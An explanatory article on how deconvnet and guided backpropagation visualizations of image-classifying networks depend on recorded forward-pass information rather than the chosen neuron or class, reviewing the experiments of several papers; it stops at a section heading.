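# How far deconvnet and guided backpropagation images depend on what a network has learned

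## How deconvnet and guided backpropagation draw their pictures

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation visualize what happens inside a neural network that classifies images. Both start from a trained network, an image and one chosen neuron. They send a signal from that neuron backward through the layers to the pixels, producing a new image that should show what in the original made the neuron respond. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvnet this way in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) followed with guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*.

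The pictures are unusually clear, and Zeiler and Fergus read them as showing learned features that progress from edges in the lower layers to whole objects in the upper ones. But Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) found in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that the pictures barely change when one selects a different neuron. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that deconvnet and guided backpropagation mostly restore the input image. The dispute depends on details of the backward computation, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

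### The network

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the three colours, and returns a score for each class it can tell apart. Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. That function is a stack of layers, most of which repeat the same few operations.

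The main operation is convolution with a filter, which is a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats this. Take a strip of three pixels with brightness (3, 3, 0) and a filter with the two weights (1, −1). At the left position the filter gives 3 − 3 = 0, and at the right position it gives 3 − 0 = 3. This filter responds where brightness drops from left to right, so it detects one sort of edge. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map, and each entry is the output of one neuron, which applies that filter at one position. Filters in the second layer take the first layer's feature maps as input, and so on up the network.

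A ReLU follows each convolution, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero ($\max(x, 0)$). Many layers then apply max-pooling, which divides a feature map into small windows and keeps only the largest number in each. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates pooling with 2 by 2 windows that do not overlap, which halves the map's height and width.

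In the top layers, which are fully connected, each neuron takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below. The last of these layers produces the class scores, also called logits, which a function called the softmax turns into probabilities. People who visualize a class usually start from its score rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which generated images to represent a class, used the score because a class's probability can also go up when the scores of the other classes go down.

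A network starts with arbitrary weights and learns better ones from many labelled images. Training compares the network's output with the correct labels, computes how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The network in the 2013 paper had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet 2012 collection, which cover 1,000 classes. Training took about twelve days on one graphics card.

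First-layer filters can be viewed directly as small colour patches because their weights apply to pixels. A fourth-layer filter's weights apply to the third layer's feature maps, and they don't form a recognizable image. Researchers therefore wanted a method that maps a high-level neuron back to pixels.

### What goes into the backward pass

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe deconvnet and its relatives as reversed networks. Each layer of the classifier has a matching reverse layer that takes an array shaped like the original layer's output and returns one shaped like its input. Chained together, the reverse layers map any layer's output to an array the size of the image.

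The input at the top is the neuron selector, an array of zeros with a single non-zero entry at the neuron of interest. Zeiler and Fergus kept the neuron's activation as that entry, whereas computing a derivative uses 1. The choice doesn't affect the displayed picture, because under all the rules discussed below, multiplying the selector by a positive number multiplies the picture by the same number, and rescaling for display removes that factor.

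The reversed network goes back through a convolution using the same learned filters in transposed form. It multiplies a copy of the filter by each entry of the backward signal, places each copy where the filter had read its input, and adds the copies where they overlap. In the strip of three pixels, a backward signal of (0, 3) and the filter (1, −1) give (0, 3, −3), a light pixel next to a dark one where the edge had been. In two dimensions, as Zeiler and Fergus note, this is the same as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving with it. The backward step did not use the brightness values (3, 3, 0). Because convolution is linear, this step needs nothing from the forward pass and is the same for every image.

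Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each window, so a 2-by-2 window loses three of its four numbers and the position of the one that remains. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded that position during the forward pass, in variables they called switches. If a window holds 1 and 5 in its upper row and 0 and 3 in its lower row, pooling passes on the 5 and the switch records "upper right". When a signal of 2 arrives from the layer above, the reversed layer puts the 2 in the upper right corner and zeros in the other three. If windows overlap and the same position holds the largest number in several of them, that position receives the sum of their signals.

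The ReLU mask is 1 wherever the input to the ReLU was positive and 0 elsewhere. The main difference between deconvnet and an ordinary derivative is that the derivative uses this mask and deconvnet doesn't.

Mahendran and Vedaldi call the masks and switches together "bottleneck information" because they hold much less than the image does. Apart from the activation that Zeiler and Fergus leave in the selector, the image can influence the backward pass only through these masks and switches. There are still many of them, with a mask entry for every ReLU and a switch for every pooling window, at every position in every feature map. Those in the lower layers closely follow the layout of the photograph.

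The array produced at the bottom of the network has positive and negative entries, so researchers must choose how to display it as an image. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel, which gives a brightness map that ignores sign. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed the values through an S-shaped curve to make them clearer in print.

### Three rules for the ReLU

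Simonyan and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus's preprint. They used the gradient map, which is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative would change the score a lot. Near the end of the paper, they compared the gradient computation with deconvnet, layer by layer.

Deconvnet and the derivative both send the signal back through a convolution using the flipped filter. They also treat max-pooling the same way, because the derivative of a maximum is 1 at the position of the largest input and 0 elsewhere, and a switch records that position. They differ only at the ReLU, where the derivative passes the signal back if the forward input was positive, while deconvnet passes it back if the signal itself is positive.

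Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge the resemblance in the published 2014 version of their paper. They list one more difference. Their network normalizes contrast across feature maps, and deconvnet skips this step on the way down. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested skipping the similar normalization layers in AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and found that it had little effect on the pictures.

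Guided backpropagation, which came a year later, applies both conditions. Nie and colleagues write all three rules in one notation. Let $y_i$ be the number that went into the $i$-th ReLU of a layer during the forward pass, $R_i$ the signal arriving at that ReLU from above during the backward pass, and $T_i$ the signal it sends further down. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Then

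$$T_i = R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_i > 0] \quad \text{(gradient)}$$

$$T_i = R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_i > 0] \quad \text{(deconvnet)}$$

$$T_i = R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_i > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_i > 0] \quad \text{(guided backpropagation)}$$

The deconvnet rule is itself a ReLU applied to the backward signal, so it is usually called the "backward ReLU". An example with four neurons is enough to show how the rules differ.

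| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal $R$ | −1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 was active, and its signal of −1 means that more activity there would have lowered the output under study. The gradient keeps this signal, while deconvnet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. The ReLU switched off neurons 2 and 4, so a small change in their inputs would not have affected anything above them, and their gradient is correctly zero. Deconvnet still passes signals of 4 and 5 down through them, the largest values in its row. Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal at neuron 3, which was active and pushed the output up.

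The backward ReLU deletes evidence in favour of the target as well as evidence against it. Suppose that neuron B lowers the target's activity, and neuron A, one layer below, lowers B's. More activity in A then raises the target's. But the only route from the target back to A runs through B, where the signal is negative, and the backward ReLU sets it to zero. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that no formula connects the values in a deconvnet picture to the classifier's output, because the method discards negative evidence and does not normalize the signal from layer to layer. Of the three methods, only the gradient has a definite meaning, as the derivative of a known function.

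Both methods require only a small change to ordinary gradient code. *Deconvolution*, a documentation page for the PyTorch interpretability library Captum, describes the method as ordinary gradient computation with the ReLU step overridden. Captum's source code implements deconvnet and guided backpropagation in one class, with a single setting that determines whether the extra ReLU is applied to the signal before or after the forward mask. The documentation also warns that the override has no effect if a model calls ReLU as a function instead of as a module. A user who misses this gets ordinary gradients mislabeled as deconvnet or guided backpropagation results.

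The effect on the pictures is large. Nie and colleagues ran all three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat with VGG-16, a widely used classifier with sixteen layers of weights. The gradient map was very noisy. Deconvnet gave a recognizable picture overlaid with a texture-like pattern, and guided backpropagation gave a cleaner picture with part of the background missing.

The methods also differ in how much they take from the particular image:

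| | ReLU masks | Pooling switches | Backward ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | yes | no |
| Deconvnet | no | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | yes | yes, if the network has max-pooling | yes |

Samek and colleagues concluded from the middle row that deconvnet gets practically all its information about the image from the switches, since it ignores the masks. In a network without max-pooling, it therefore cannot explain an individual image and at best shows features that are salient on average.

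### How Zeiler and Fergus made their figures

Zeiler and others proposed deconvolutional networks in 2011 as a way of learning features without labels. In the 2013 paper, the reversed network serves only as a probe. It uses the trained classifier's filters and does no learning of its own.

To make the figures, Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random from each layer of the trained network. For each map, they searched the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs that the network had not trained on, for the nine strongest activations. For each activation, they ran the photograph forward through the network, stored the switches, and set every other activation in the layer to zero. They then unpooled with the switches, applied the backward ReLU, and applied the transposed filters, repeating this cycle down to the pixels. They printed the nine results in a block next to a block of the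 nine patches of photograph that had produced them.

Zeiler and Fergus compared the deconvnet pictures with the patches. One feature map in the fifth layer had responded to nine patches with little in common, but in their deconvnet pictures the foreground objects faded and the grass in the background remained. They concluded that the feature map responded to grass.

Zeiler and Fergus justified the backward ReLU by consistency, arguing that feature maps in the classifier are never negative after the ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should not be negative either. In a footnote to the 2014 version, they added that they had also tried the forward mask instead, which amounts to the gradient's rule, and that the pictures were "significantly less clear". A clearer picture is not necessarily a more accurate account of the neuron, and the footnote reports no other test.

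They also checked the pictures by sliding a grey square across a photograph and measuring a feature map's activity at each position. Activity dropped sharply when the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the deconvnet picture, and they took this as validation of the method. The test supports the location but provides less evidence about the drawing inside it, because covering a dog's face would silence a face-sensitive neuron whether the lines in the picture came from the neuron's weights or from the photograph.

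Zeiler and Fergus knew that the reconstruction depends partly on the photograph. They wrote that the switch settings are specific to one image, so the reconstruction resembles a small piece of that image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. The whole interpretation of the reconstruction depends on this claim about weighting.

### Why Springenberg and colleagues changed the rule

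Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in a paper mainly about how much of the standard network design a good classifier needs. They found that they could replace max-pooling with convolutions that move two pixels at a time, which shrink the feature maps just as well. Their ImageNet version had twelve convolutional layers and about a sixth as many parameters as AlexNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of the validation images, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet.

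A network without max-pooling has no switches, so deconvnet can run without an image to show what the filters themselves have learned. This produced one small pattern per filter for the lowest three layers, but no sharp, recognizable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attributed the failure to invariance. A neuron in a higher layer responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single pattern can represent it, and a reasonable picture has to be based on a specific image.

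The ReLU masks were still available as a source of image information, and ordinary backpropagation already used them. "Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" therefore combined backpropagation's rule with deconvnet's, blocking every entry where either the forward input or the backward signal was negative. The method is called guided backpropagation because the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to ordinary backpropagation. Its stated purpose was to stop the backward flow of negative gradients, which belong to neurons that decrease the activation under study. The paper acknowledges that neither deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

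"Striving for Simplicity" compared the methods on equal terms by replacing the two-pixel steps in the trained network with 2-by-2 max-pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches. Deconvnet failed completely without them, and its pictures were visibly worse even with them. This test may have been unfair to deconvnet because the network had not trained with max-pooling, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a network that had. The comparisons were made by eye, on four photographs per figure, but the differences are large.

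Springenberg and colleagues explained the result by saying that the pattern of active ReLUs "substitutes the switches". Without the switches, which are one record of the forward pass, the method's pictures had lost their sharpness, and using the ReLU pattern, another such record, restored it. Springenberg and colleagues treated this as a practical convenience, but it also suggests that a good part of the sharpness comes from the record of the forward pass.

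Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the standard procedure makes this hard to check because it specifies the neuron twice, directly through the selector and indirectly through the masks and switches, which come from a photograph chosen because it excites that neuron. If the picture shows a dog's face for a neuron that responds to dogs' faces, the face may be there because of the selector, or because the photograph was of a dog and the masks and switches preserved its outlines. The filters of the lower and upper layers and the backward ReLU also affect the picture, so it is hard to tell which of these components determines it.

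## Choosing another neuron or class barely changes the picture

To separate the effect of the chosen neuron from that of the photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran a photograph through the network once, kept the ReLU masks and pooling switches from that run, and drew pictures for different neurons. In the deeper layers, these pictures looked almost the same. Later studies compared pictures for different class scores, on up to ten thousand images, and confirmed that deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures barely change. Most of these studies found that the gradient map does change with the class.

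### The backward pass as a function of two inputs

Mahendran and Vedaldi's test depends on how they write down the backward pass. For each layer, they write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $r$ for the mask or switches it leaves behind, if any. The reverse layer turns a backward signal $\hat{y}$ and that record into a signal $\hat{x}$ for the layer below:

$$\text{forward: } x \mapsto (y, r) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } (\hat{y}, r) \mapsto \hat{x}$$

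Chained together, the reverse layers give one function for the whole backward pass,

$$\text{picture} = \phi^{\dagger}(e, r),$$

where $e$ is the neuron selector and $r$ now stands for all the masks and switches together, the recorded forward information. The learned filters are part of the function $\phi^{\dagger}$ itself.

In this notation, Zeiler and Fergus's procedure changed $r$ every time it changed $e$, so either could have made the pictures differ. Only a test that holds one input fixed can distinguish these two explanations.

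### Eight ways of running the network backward

Before running that test, Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a family of reversed networks to learn which ingredients matter. They made three yes-or-no choices. The reverse pooling layer can use the switches, or it can ignore them and always put the signal in the centre of the window. The reverse ReLU can apply the forward mask or leave it out. It can also apply the backward ReLU or leave that out. This gives eight variants, and three of those that use the switches have names:

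| Forward ReLU mask | Backward ReLU | Name |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | SaliNet, which computes the gradient map |
| no | yes | deconvnet |
| yes | yes | DeSaliNet |
| no | no | none |

DeSaliNet treats the ReLU exactly as guided backpropagation does, and Mahendran and Vedaldi note the similarity. We can therefore read their DeSaliNet results as results for guided backpropagation on a network with max-pooling.

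They ran all eight variants on a photograph of a trilobite, selecting the neuron in the last max-pooling layer that responded most strongly to it. The edges of the fossil appeared only in variants with the backward ReLU. Adding the forward masks made the picture considerably sharper. The switches helped only a little, and a variant with the masks and the backward ReLU but no switches produced an arguably crisper picture than deconvnet. This is consistent with what Springenberg and colleagues saw when they removed the switches from guided backpropagation.

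The backward ReLU is necessary for the edges, but it can't be sufficient. In a variant that uses neither masks nor switches, the photograph determines only the choice of neuron, so the backward pass has no information about where the trilobite's edges were. The backward ReLU has to act on a signal that recorded masks or switches have already shaped.

The edges of the strip in the previous section show what the backward ReLU contributes. The filter (1, −1) had responded to a drop from light to dark. A backward signal of 3 at that place produces (3, −3), light and then dark, as in the original. A signal of −3 would produce (−3, 3), the same edge reversed. In a real network, many filters at neighbouring positions contribute to the same pixels, and with mixed signs their contributions partly cancel. The backward ReLU passes only positive signals, so every contributing filter produces its edge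 in the same direction as in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this preserving the polarity of the activations, and they rank it first among the causes of sharpness, followed by the masks and then the switches.

### Another neuron, the same photograph

For the main test, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house forward through AlexNet and kept $r$ fixed. They then produced images for three selectors: the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, and a mixture of all the neurons with random non-negative weights. They did this with deconvnet, DeSaliNet and the gradient, both at pool5, the last max-pooling layer, and at fc8, the layer that produces the class scores.

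The pictures barely differed, particularly at fc8. The mixture is the most striking case, because a picture meant to show what one class score responds to looked like a picture of a random blend of all thousand scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the output depends mainly on $r$, and that these methods are therefore poor at characterizing individual neurons, especially deep ones.

This evidence has some limits. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed the pictures side by side but did not measure the distance between them. They also required the randomly picked neuron to give a non-zero picture, which excludes neurons whose signal falls to zero on the way down. The finding concerns deep layers. In the first layer, a neuron's picture is just its own filter placed at its position in the image, so it depends completely on which neuron one chooses. The choice of neuron loses its influence somewhere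 between the first layer and pool5, but the experiment doesn't show where.

The test shows that the picture hardly depends on the chosen neuron once the photograph has gone through the network. The picture can still reflect what the network learned, because the masks and switches record how the learned filters responded to the photograph. Different filters would have activated different ReLUs and changed where the switches pointed. The test doesn't establish whether the picture depends on the weights, which has to be examined separately for the early and the late layers.

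Some other ways of visualizing neurons, such as activation maximization, avoid the problem. Activation maximization starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the chosen neuron more active. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the case against deconvnet doesn't apply here because the starting image is not a photograph picked for that neuron, and because the masks and switches change at every step and so drift away from their initial values.

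The pictures did cover more of the image with depth. Pictures for pool5 filled a patch in the middle, and pictures for fc8 filled the frame. This doesn't necessarily mean that the deeper neuron had selected a larger object. Mahendran and Vedaldi took a DeSaliNet picture of a neuron near the top of VGG-16's convolutional layers and raised its pixel values to the power 0.1, which makes very faint values visible (0.000001 becomes about 0.25). The signal extended far beyond the patch visible in the original picture, over the neuron's whole receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect it. They also ran the network backward without any recorded information, first with the learned filters and then with random ones, and found that the way the signal fades toward the sides depends on the architecture rather than on the weights or the photograph. This fading is expected, because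 a pixel in the middle of the receptive field is connected to the neuron by many more routes through overlapping filters than a pixel at the edge.

### How much of the photograph survives in the record

If the recorded information dominates the picture, it must contain a good deal of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi estimated how much it contains by training inverse networks, which reconstruct a photograph from the output of the original network. They gave the inverse networks the recorded masks, the recorded switches or both as additional input, and compared the reconstruction errors on photographs not used in training.

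The error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone. With both records, it was 46% lower than with the masks alone and 15% lower than with the switches alone. These percentages only compare the errors with each other, and don't measure how close any reconstruction came to the original photograph.

This ranking reverses the one from the eight variants, where the masks affected the picture more than the switches. The two results are probably compatible. A trained inverse network can learn to use whatever information the switches contain, while the reversed network applies fixed rules and uses the switches only to decide where in a small window to put a number. Moving a number from the corner of a 2-by-2 window to its centre shifts the picture slightly, whereas dropping the masks lets signals through at neurons that were never active.

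Neither record contains any intensities. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this with a well-known fact about the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers but keeping the phases produces an odd-looking image, but the edges and shapes of the original are still easy to recognize.

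In this comparison, the switches and the backward ReLU correspond to the phase. The switches store position, much as changing a wave's phase moves it sideways. The backward ReLU fixes whether an edge runs from light to dark or from dark to light, much as shifting the phase by half a cycle turns the wave upside down. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed a photograph reconstructed from its phases with random amplitudes next to deconvnet and DeSaliNet pictures made from random positive selectors, and the three look similar. No theorem connects the two cases, but the analogy makes the result less surprising, because a procedure that keeps the position and direction of the edges and discards their strengths will return a recognizable line drawing of almost any photograph.

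### Finding the object without being told which one

The pictures still emphasize some parts of the photograph more than others. Simonyan and colleagues reported in 2013 that the gradient of a class score concentrates on the main object in the image, and they used it to locate objects. To reconcile this with the finding that the class score hardly matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the gradient and DeSaliNet emphasize whatever foreground object the network detected in the forward pass, regardless of the neuron selected afterward.

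They tested how well this works on 4,276 ImageNet photographs for which other researchers had marked the exact outline of the foreground object. For each photograph, they ran the network backward from the highest class score and made a brightness map as Simonyan and colleagues had. They passed this map to GrabCut, a standard program that turns a rough indication of an object's location into a precise outline. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob for every photograph. The table gives the share of pixels labelled correctly and the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover.

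| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet IoU | AlexNet pixels correct | VGG-16 IoU | VGG-16 pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07% | 82.82% | 56.33% | 82.45% |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57% | 82.31% | 56.25% | 83.29% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 75.85% | 48.16% | 76.52% |
| Fixed blob (no network) | 46.27% | 78.97% | 46.27% | 78.97% |

The gradient and DeSaliNet came close to the 57.3% of a specialized system trained with bounding boxes and example outlines. Deconvnet was barely better than the blob on one measure and worse on the other. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference to the masks, which the gradient and DeSaliNet use and deconvnet does not. DeSaliNet's sharper pictures brought no advantage over the blurry gradient, possibly because a map that marks only an object's outline leaves holes in the middle.

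The photographs came from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 that the networks had trained on. For most of the categories, the networks had no matching class score, yet the maps still located objects. This supports the view that the location comes from the forward pass, but only indirectly, because Mahendran and Vedaldi always used the most active score here and didn't repeat the segmentation with a randomly chosen one.

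### Measuring the effect for class scores

In a 2018 study focused on classes, Nie and colleagues first used a trained VGG-16 to visualize their tabby cat image for the highest class score and for several scores picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from one class to another, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

Nie and colleagues then measured the difference. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each, and computed the $l_2$ distance between the maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixels. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in the trained network and in a VGG-16 with random weights. In the trained network, the distance was slightly larger for deconvnet than for guided backpropagation,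 which they took as a sign that guided backpropagation sacrifices even more sensitivity to the class to produce cleaner pictures.

A large distance isn't necessarily good, since a method that produced new random noise for each class would also score very well. The distances are therefore evidence against deconvnet and guided backpropagation, but they don't establish that the gradient explains a class usefully. The measure is also less reliable for ranking methods that fall in between. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeated the comparison with two fixed classes and again found much smaller distances for deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. Deep Taylor decomposition had a somewhat larger distance than those two, but the paper still classed it as insensitive after looking at individual pictures.

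Nie and colleagues also used an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, though the two images look the same to a person. They argued that if a method shows what drove the decision, its pictures for the two images should differ a lot, because the predicted class and the activity in the intermediate layers have changed. If it restores the input, the pictures should hardly differ. The gradient map changed significantly, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures remained almost the same.

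This is one pair of images, and stability under such an attack is not a fault in itself. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had reported similar stability as a strength. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. Their Grad-CAM map for the class "boxer" still marked the dog, although the network now gave that class a probability of about $10^{-20}$. But they used the same class before and after the attack, and their map moved from the dog to the cat when they changed the class within one image. Guided backpropagation gives the same picture when the class changes, whether the image stays the same or changes imperceptibly, which shows that the picture depends on the pixels rather than the class.

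Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on 200 validation images. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical images. The many methods they tested fell into two groups. One group, which included deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1. The remaining methods had values between 0.4 and 0.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that divide a class score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeat this down to the pixels. With one of the insensitive variants, Sixt and colleagues made maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a single photograph, and the two maps are indistinguishable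 by eye.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. For each image, they compared the map for the class that VGG-16 considered most likely with the map for the class it considered least likely, such as a Cardigan Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. The least likely class is not in the image, so its map should be uninformative, and the correlation between the two maps should be near 0. They used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important. For guided backpropagation it was close to 1 whichever layer they made the maps at, meaning that the two maps ranked the pixels in almost the same order.

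Maps for different classes can be similar for a legitimate reason. Two breeds of dog share fur, ears and snouts, and a network may well use the same pixels as evidence for both. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) covered parts of a grid of four photographs, two of which showed different kinds of dog, and measured the change in the score for one dog. Parts of the other dog affected that score too, so a map that marked both dogs would have been right about the network. Shared evidence could explain some of the similarity in tests with randomly chosen classes, although with 1,000 classes most random pairs are unrelated. It could explain very little of the similarity between maps for a corgi and a spider.

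The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce high-resolution maps but do not discriminate between classes. The second point had become standard enough by January 2025 that the survey states it without argument.

### The disagreement about the gradient

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) group the gradient with deconvnet and guided backpropagation, and several later authors repeat this. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) cites their paper for the claim that gradient maps do not discriminate between classes. Nie and colleagues tested this in the same year and found that gradient maps do discriminate between classes.

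A result from Rebuffi and colleagues suggests how both could be right about what they saw. They tested a version of the gradient map that adds up the three colour channels with their signs. The maps for the most and least likely classes were negatively correlated, so pixels that would raise the corgi's score tended to lower the spider's. Suppose a pixel has a derivative of 2 for the corgi and −2 for the spider. Its values in the two signed maps are far apart, but if one displays absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the pixel is equally bright in both. The bright region can then keep its shape while the signs inside it change completely, and someone who looks at a small, blurry print will mostly notice the shape.

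This can't be the whole explanation, since Nie and colleagues also saw large changes by eye. But the measurements mostly support Nie and colleagues. Of the three methods in the 2016 test, the gradient does respond to the chosen class, and the finding of insensitivity holds firmly for the two that use the backward ReLU. All these measurements concern class scores. For neurons in the middle of the network, which Zeiler and Fergus mostly visualized, the evidence is still the pictures from 2016.

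### Asking people to name the class

Most of these tests used ImageNet, where a photograph normally has a single labelled object. Sixt and colleagues think this is one reason the problem went unnoticed for years. If the only object in the photograph is a dog, a picture of the main object and a picture of the evidence for "dog" look the same. They add that nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so it is easy to blame an odd picture on the network rather than on the method.

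Selvaraju and colleagues had avoided this in 2016 by choosing images with exactly two labelled categories from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. They made a picture for one of the categories and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two it depicted. According to the short version of *Grad-CAM* (2016), the workers chose between the two categories present in the image, so guessing would be right half the time. Forty-three workers rated pictures for 90 combinations of image and category, and each picture received nine ratings.

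Workers named the right category in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation and 53.33% with deconvnet, where guessing would give 50%. The nine ratings of each picture are not independent, so the sample is closer to 90 than to 810. With 90 coin flips, anything between about 40% and 60% is unremarkable, so neither result is clearly different from chance. Selvaraju and colleagues pointed out that guided backpropagation produced the more attractive pictures but scored lower. The difference is in the same direction as the distances Nie and colleagues reported, but with a sample this small it could be luck.

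The study also tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with the paper's new method, Grad-CAM. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each feature map, uses these averages as weights, and adds up the weighted feature maps to get a coarse heat map for the class. Multiplying this heat map with the guided backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel, keeps the fine lines only where the heat map is bright. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, more often than with guided backpropagation alone. The information about the class in these pictures comes mostly from the heat map, while guided backpropagation adds the fine lines.

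They also covered patches of 2,510 images and recorded how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and each method's map was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.261 for the combination, so neither map closely matches the patches that matter.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers a pair of pictures for the same correct prediction, one from AlexNet and one from the more accurate VGG-16, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. With guided backpropagation, VGG-16 received an average score of 1.00, or "slightly more reliable". The pictures therefore carry enough information about the network for people to tell the two apart, but so little about the class that people could not tell a dog from a cat.

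### Why the same object appears for every class

Gu and colleagues explain this by tracing the signal back through the network. They developed the explanation for layer-wise relevance propagation, after finding that it gave nearly identical maps for the three most likely classes and for a random set of ten others on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They also apply it to deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient. In the fully connected layers, the signal can reach only neurons that were active in the forward pass, and in the pooling layers it can reach only the position with the largest value. The pixels it can reach are therefore fixed before anyone chooses a class. If the network responded strongly to a dog and weakly to the wall behind it, most of the open routes lead to the dog, whether the signal starts from "dog" or "teapot".

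This explains why the maps mark an object, but not fully why they are the same for all classes. The gradient uses the same masks and switches, but its values change with the class. Sixt and colleagues also reject the masks and switches as the cause. They trace the insensitivity of relevance propagation to the repeated multiplication of non-negative numbers, which makes the signals from different classes align as they travel back toward the input.

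A small calculation shows why it matters whether negative numbers can take part. Take an image with three pixels, two on the object and one in the background, and two neurons in an upper layer. Because both neurons share the same open routes, their pictures are nearly alike, say (5, 5, 1) and (5, 4, 1). Class A has a weight of 1 for the first neuron and −0.9 for the second, and class B has the opposite, −0.9 and 1. Adding up the pictures with these weights gives:

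| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative weights kept | (0.5, 1.4, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.1) |
| Negative weights deleted | (5, 5, 1) | (5, 4, 1) |

With the negative weights, most of what the two neurons share cancels, and what remains depends strongly on the class. Without them, nothing cancels, so the shared part makes up almost the whole picture and the two classes look the same. In both pictures the object is much brighter than the background, so they seem well focused. A real network deletes negative signals at every ReLU instead of just once, which makes the effect stronger.

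By the same reasoning, one remedy is to restore the subtraction. Gu and colleagues make one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, subtract the second from the first, and keep the positive values. The resulting maps differ between classes. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not solve the underlying problem, because each of the two maps is still almost independent of the class and the method displays the small difference between them.

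A map of this kind can still do well in tests that seem to require knowledge of the class. In the Pointing Game, a method gets a point if the brightest spot in its map for a class lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. Rebuffi and colleagues ran it on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. With VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored 75.8%, while always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%. On the difficult images, where the object covers less than a quarter of the area and an object of another class is present, guided backpropagation fell to 53.0% and pointing at the centre to 42.4%. Grad-CAM fell less, from 86.6% on all images to 74.0%. Guided backpropagation still beat the centre on the difficult images, as one would expect from a map that reliably lands on some object, but it often missed the object in question.

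## Why a network with random weights gives back the input image

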